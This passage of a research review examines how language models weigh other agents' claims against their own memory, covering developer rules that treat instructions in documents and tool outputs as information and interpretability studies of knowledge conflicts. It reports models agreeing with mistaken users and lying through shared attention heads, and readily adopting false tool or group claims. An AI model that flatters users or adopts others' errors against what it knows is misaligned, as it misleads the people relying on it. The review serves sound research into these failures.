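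The models were also better at judging whether a partner's successes and failures called for a different decision than at choosing the best action. In 36 pairs of scenarios that differed in the partner's history or in how its results came about, Claude Sonnet 5 always changed or kept its decision correctly, but it chose the best action in both versions of only 86% of the pairs. After a failure, it sometimes paid for more protection than the risk justified. These scenarios don't show whether a model can recognise a good adviser from its messages, because the prompts stated how partners behave, and no partner contradicted something the model already knew.

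### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025 version) both address text from agents other than the model's user or operator (the business that deploys it). Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and messages from such agents as information, not as orders. If a user shares an email containing instructions, for example, Claude should consider that the email contains them, but act on what the user wants. The Model Spec similarly gives no authority by default to instructions in quoted text, attached files or tool outputs.

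The constitution treats whether to believe the text as a separate question from whether to obey it. It asks Claude to judge how reliable its inputs are, so Claude might trust an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but be sceptical of a low-quality website. It also asks Claude to treat other agents, including copies of itself, much as it would colleagues, with reasonable good faith but some caution, and to adjust as it learns how they behave. The Model Spec's rule calls such material untrusted but covers only whether the model should obey it, so a model that treats a tool's output as information still has to work out whether that information is true.

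Suppose another agent writes, "The maximum dose is 40 grams. Update the patient leaflet." Neither document would let that message authorise the change. But if the user then asks for the maximum dose, the model has to judge whether the agent's claim is true, and the rule about instructions doesn't help with that. A user who is entitled to give the model orders can also be wrong about the dose. Nearly all the peers in the experiments above only stated an answer, so a model could follow the rule about instructions perfectly and still adopt every one of their mistakes.

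## What inside a model decides between memory and claim

When a model adopts another agent's mistake, its own answer can still be present inside the model. Researchers can look for that answer in openly available models, whose internal numbers they can read and change.

### How a model carries two answers

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The model's layers add to these numbers one after another. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to score every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities.

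Each attention head copies information from some of the earlier tokens and adds it at the current position. Feed-forward blocks add the rest, working on one token at a time, and they seem to store many of the facts a model learned in training. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found two heads in the small model GPT-2 that carry a country's name to the position where the model is about to name the capital. One of these heads can map the country to its capital by itself.

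Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" One attention head copies "London" from the first sentence, while another uses "Poland" to retrieve "Warsaw". If the network adds 5 to Warsaw's score and 4 to London's, Warsaw leads by 1. The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds between them, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1 for Warsaw. If the network added 8 to London's score instead, London would lead by 3, or about 20 to 1, even though Warsaw's score hadn't changed. No part of the network has to compare the two answers or decide which source to believe.

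### Heads that favor memory or context

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) measured how each of the 384 attention heads in a Pythia model affected the scores of two capitals, the true one the model had memorized and a false one stated in the prompt. Multiplying the output of one head that favored the memorized capital by −0.7 raised the share of false answers from 26% to 86% and cut the share of true answers from 43% to 4%. Pushing the model toward its memory was harder, and strengthening the same head raised true answers only to 50%.

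The head mostly promoted geographical words rather than judging truth. The same change didn't work for other kinds of fact, where the model gave fewer answers of either sort. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) located the conflict in later layers, where information from "memory heads" and "context heads" merges. Removing selected heads increased the use of memory by 44.0% or the use of context by 38.5%, depending on which heads were removed.

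This division of heads into two kinds depends on the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* describes four heads in a small Gemma model. When the prompt contained one false sentence, switching off any one of them raised the probability of the false capital by 11 to 18 percentage points. When a coherent passage supported the false capital, switching off two of the four individually lowered its probability by 13 and 17 points. A head's effect evidently depends on the output of earlier layers.

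The effects of changing several heads aren't additive either. With the coherent passage, the Gemma model gave the true capital a probability of 3%. Changing the most effective head raised this to 12%, and changing the best three raised it to 24%, but changing the best ten raised it to only 14%.

### The same conflict in 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models and varied the prompt much more widely. "False answers" in the table are those that follow the false statement.

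| What they varied | Effect |
|---|---|
| Model size | Larger models gave the memorized answer more often (rank correlation 0.53) |
| How common the country's name is | Models gave more memorized answers for common names in 17 of 31 cases; no relation in Qwen3-32B |
| Training after the base model | Memorized answers fell 12.7 points in Qwen3, rose 20.9 in Ministral-3 Instruct and fell 5.0 in Ministral-3 Reasoning |
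| A coherent passage instead of one false sentence | More false answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points |
| Unrelated biology text between the false sentence and the question | False answers rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but fell 39 points in a Ministral-3 base model |
| The same text before the false sentence | 41% false answers in Pythia-2.8B |
| "is not London" instead of "is London" | 42 points fewer false answers in Pythia-12B; little change in Pythia-160M |
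| One extra copy of the false sentence | 85% to 97% false answers in every Pythia model |
| Wording of the question | Changed the rate of memorized answers by up to 95 points |

The effect of wording is hard to explain if models have a stable preference for memory or context. Qwen3-14B never favored the memorized capital after "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", but favored it 95% of the time after "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Neither wording is evidence about whether the earlier sentence in the context was true.

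The question-and-answer layout resembles a reading exercise, so much of this difference may be task acceptance. The researchers gave every model raw text, without the markers that normally surround a user's message to a chat model, so the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary conversations. Still, a study that used only one of these wordings could easily have reached the opposite conclusion about Qwen3-14B.

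### Reading the outcome before the answer

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained probes on Llama3-8B's activations just before it answered a question. One probe classified whether a passage in the prompt supported or contradicted the model's remembered answer. Its accuracy was no better than chance in the early layers but reached about 90% by the 14th layer. Another probe predicted whether the model would give its remembered answer or the passage's, and its accuracy kept improving until the 16th layer. The researchers infer that the model detects a conflict before resolving it.

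The main results come from passages with swapped names, so the probe may partly have detected incoherent text rather than a clash with memory.

A single internal quantity can set how much a model relies on its context. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey instructions such as "Ignore the context". They found that one direction in the residual stream, a fixed pattern across its numbers, encoded the instruction. When they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along this direction themselves, the model gave both the context's answer and the memorized answer correctly on 83% of questions, compared with 95% when the prompt included the instruction. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the ordinary chat version, which hadn't had this training.

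Several studies used versions of this 32-layer Llama model, so it is possible to put their findings in order, although their tasks and methods differed:

| Layer | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 to 16 | The instruction to use or ignore the context takes effect (Minder and colleagues) |
| 14 | A probe detects the conflict most accurately (Zhao and colleagues) |
| About 19 | The model's preference shifts to a user's wrong answer (Wang and colleagues) |
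| 24 | The model retrieves the memorized answer or the context's answer (Minder and colleagues) |
| About 25 | A claimed number's influence moves to the position where the model will answer (*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*) |

Fouilhé and colleagues also found that the two answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network, in every model family they tested. They used the logit lens, which turns the residual stream at an intermediate layer into word scores as if that layer were the last. An answer could already be influencing earlier layers in a form that the lens can't detect.

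*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) builds a probe that checks for a conflict at every token a model writes during long reasoning. The probe could show whether a conflict it detects early still affects the model's reasoning hundreds of words later.

These signals show which answer the model is leaning toward giving, but not whether it has changed its estimate of the facts. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looked for the attention heads that matter when a model agrees with a mistaken user and when it lies. In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, heads that mattered for one tended to matter for the other, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.93. This fits the idea that models often agree without being convinced. But both tasks end in a false answer, so the shared heads might just move a model away from its memory. A useful test would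 be whether the same heads matter when good evidence persuades a model to correct a mistake.

### A formula for combining memory and claim

Kawada and Kellis propose a general formula in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. If q(y) is the probability a model gives answer y before it hears a claim, its probability afterwards is proportional to:

q(y)^w × e^φ(y)

Here w is the weight the model keeps on its original preferences. The term φ is the strength of the claim and is zero for every answer except the one the claim names. With w = 1, the formula reduces to the exponential tilt that Guo and colleagues found. Bayes' rule also requires w = 1, because another agent's claim is no reason to flatten the model's preferences among the answers.

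In the running example, suppose Y is the only other answer and the claim multiplies the odds of X by 7. With w = 1, the probability of X rises to 44%, as before. With w = 0.4, it rises to 74%, so the model switches to X.

The researchers tested the formula on arithmetic problems with nine open models. The log-odds after a claim rose almost linearly with the log-odds before it, as the formula requires. The weight was between 0 and 0.44 when a tool supplied the number and between 0.30 and 0.85 when a user did. Tests in other subjects also gave weights well below 1.

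The assumption that a claim affects only the answer it names fits the results less well. The named number received 31% to 60% of the total push, and the rest went to other answers, sometimes including the right one. The formula therefore describes whether a model adopts a claim better than it describes the claim's effect on other answers.

The formula also predicts that when two messages agree, the model will discount what it inferred from the first, so the second will add less. This happened in all nine models, though the discount was smaller than predicted in seven and larger in two. Exact repeats usually added much less than the formula predicts, but one extra copy of a false sentence had a large effect on the Pythia models. This difference may be because the nine models had instruction training and the Pythia models didn't.

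A weight below 1 can be reasonable. On most problems where a model had a habitual wrong answer, it gave that answer a higher probability than the right one before anyone had made a claim. A model with such unreliable preferences may be right to give them less weight. But this wouldn't explain why the weight was lower for tools than for users, because under Bayes' rule a more reliable source should increase φ and leave w unchanged.

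The formula also implies that a model is easiest to persuade of errors to which it already assigns a high probability. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but accepted other wrong answers about as far from the truth only 6% of the time. A copy of the model would tend to offer the errors that the model is most likely to accept.

### Is the speaker's reliability represented?

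The mechanisms described so far mostly respond to the claim, though some respond to more than the presence of a word. When Kawada and Kellis attributed a number to an unrelated problem, Llama-3.1-8B adopted it 33% of the time, versus 86% when they presented the same number as an answer. But none of this shows that the model has estimated how often the speaker is right. The direction that Minder and colleagues found encodes an instruction, and a user could tell a model to ignore a reliable document.

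The speaker's label has large effects. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a model gave in to a group's wrong answer at least 98% of the time when the answer came in messages marked as tool output, and 81% of the time when the group was anonymous. It gave in to a single user 44% of the time. A probe on the last layer found the right answer in under 1% of the tool cases, far below the 25% expected by chance. The probe result adds little, because the last layer mainly encodes what the model is about to write. The comparison with the user changes the number of speakers as well as the label. The model could also have learned to copy tool messages without estimating how accurate tools are.

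Wang and colleagues conclude that models don't encode a user's expertise at all. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average activity for users who called themselves intermediate and advanced had a similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the same direction. For beginners and advanced users it was 0.903. Whether the prompt said "I believe" or "they believe" made a much greater difference. But the last layer is a poor place to look for facts about a speaker, because the model may have used them in earlier layers and then dropped them. Similar averages can also hide a small difference that affects the answer.

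*Do You Trust Me?* (2026) found that, in models from three families, probes could distinguish stories labelled high in trustworthiness from those labelled low. The information is therefore available in some form, but that doesn't show that the models use it when deciding what to believe.

A probe can find information that has no effect on the answer, as Kawada and Kellis showed with an arithmetic check. The last digit of a sum or product is easy to work out, and a claimed result with the wrong last digit must be wrong. Probes could read whether a number passed this check in both Llama-3.1-8B (84% accuracy) and Gemma-4-E4B (75%). Pushing the residual stream along the corresponding direction changed Gemma's answers but left Llama's almost unchanged, even though the information was at least as easy to read in Llama.

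When Zhang, Jiang and Lu swapped two sources' histories, GPT-6 Sol always sided with the source that had the better record, so some models must carry information about a speaker's record in a form they can use. It is still unknown whether such a model forms a general estimate of reliability or follows a rule that works only when the prompt lists past results.

### What would show source vigilance

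Researchers could repeat the experiment with swapped histories on an open model that responds to them. They would train a probe on the model's activity just before a source makes its claim, to predict how often that source has been right. Accurate and inaccurate sources would have to make the same claims on the same subjects, so that the probe couldn't rely on content. A probe trained on past records should also work when the prompt states a source's accuracy as a percentage. Researchers might need separate probes for a source's motives and its competence.

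Changing the model's activations along the direction the probe finds would also have to change what the model accepts. Raising the value for one source should make the model accept that source's claims more readily, without affecting how it treats other sources. Lowering the value to the level of guessing should leave the source with no influence, and lowering it further should make the model more likely to reject a claim because the source made it. A change of the same size in a random direction should have none of these effects.

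The model should still correctly answer "What did the source say?" after each of these changes. If it can't, the researchers have probably found a switch that controls whether the model uses the context, like the one Minder and colleagues found, rather than an estimate of the speaker's reliability.

Qwen3.5-27B would be a good model to study because it did not use the sources' records until the prompt added a ledger of the facts and a rule for weighing them. If the records could be read from its activity equally well without the rule, the model had the information but failed to use it. If they could be read only with the rule, the model had not inferred which source was more reliable before the rule was added.
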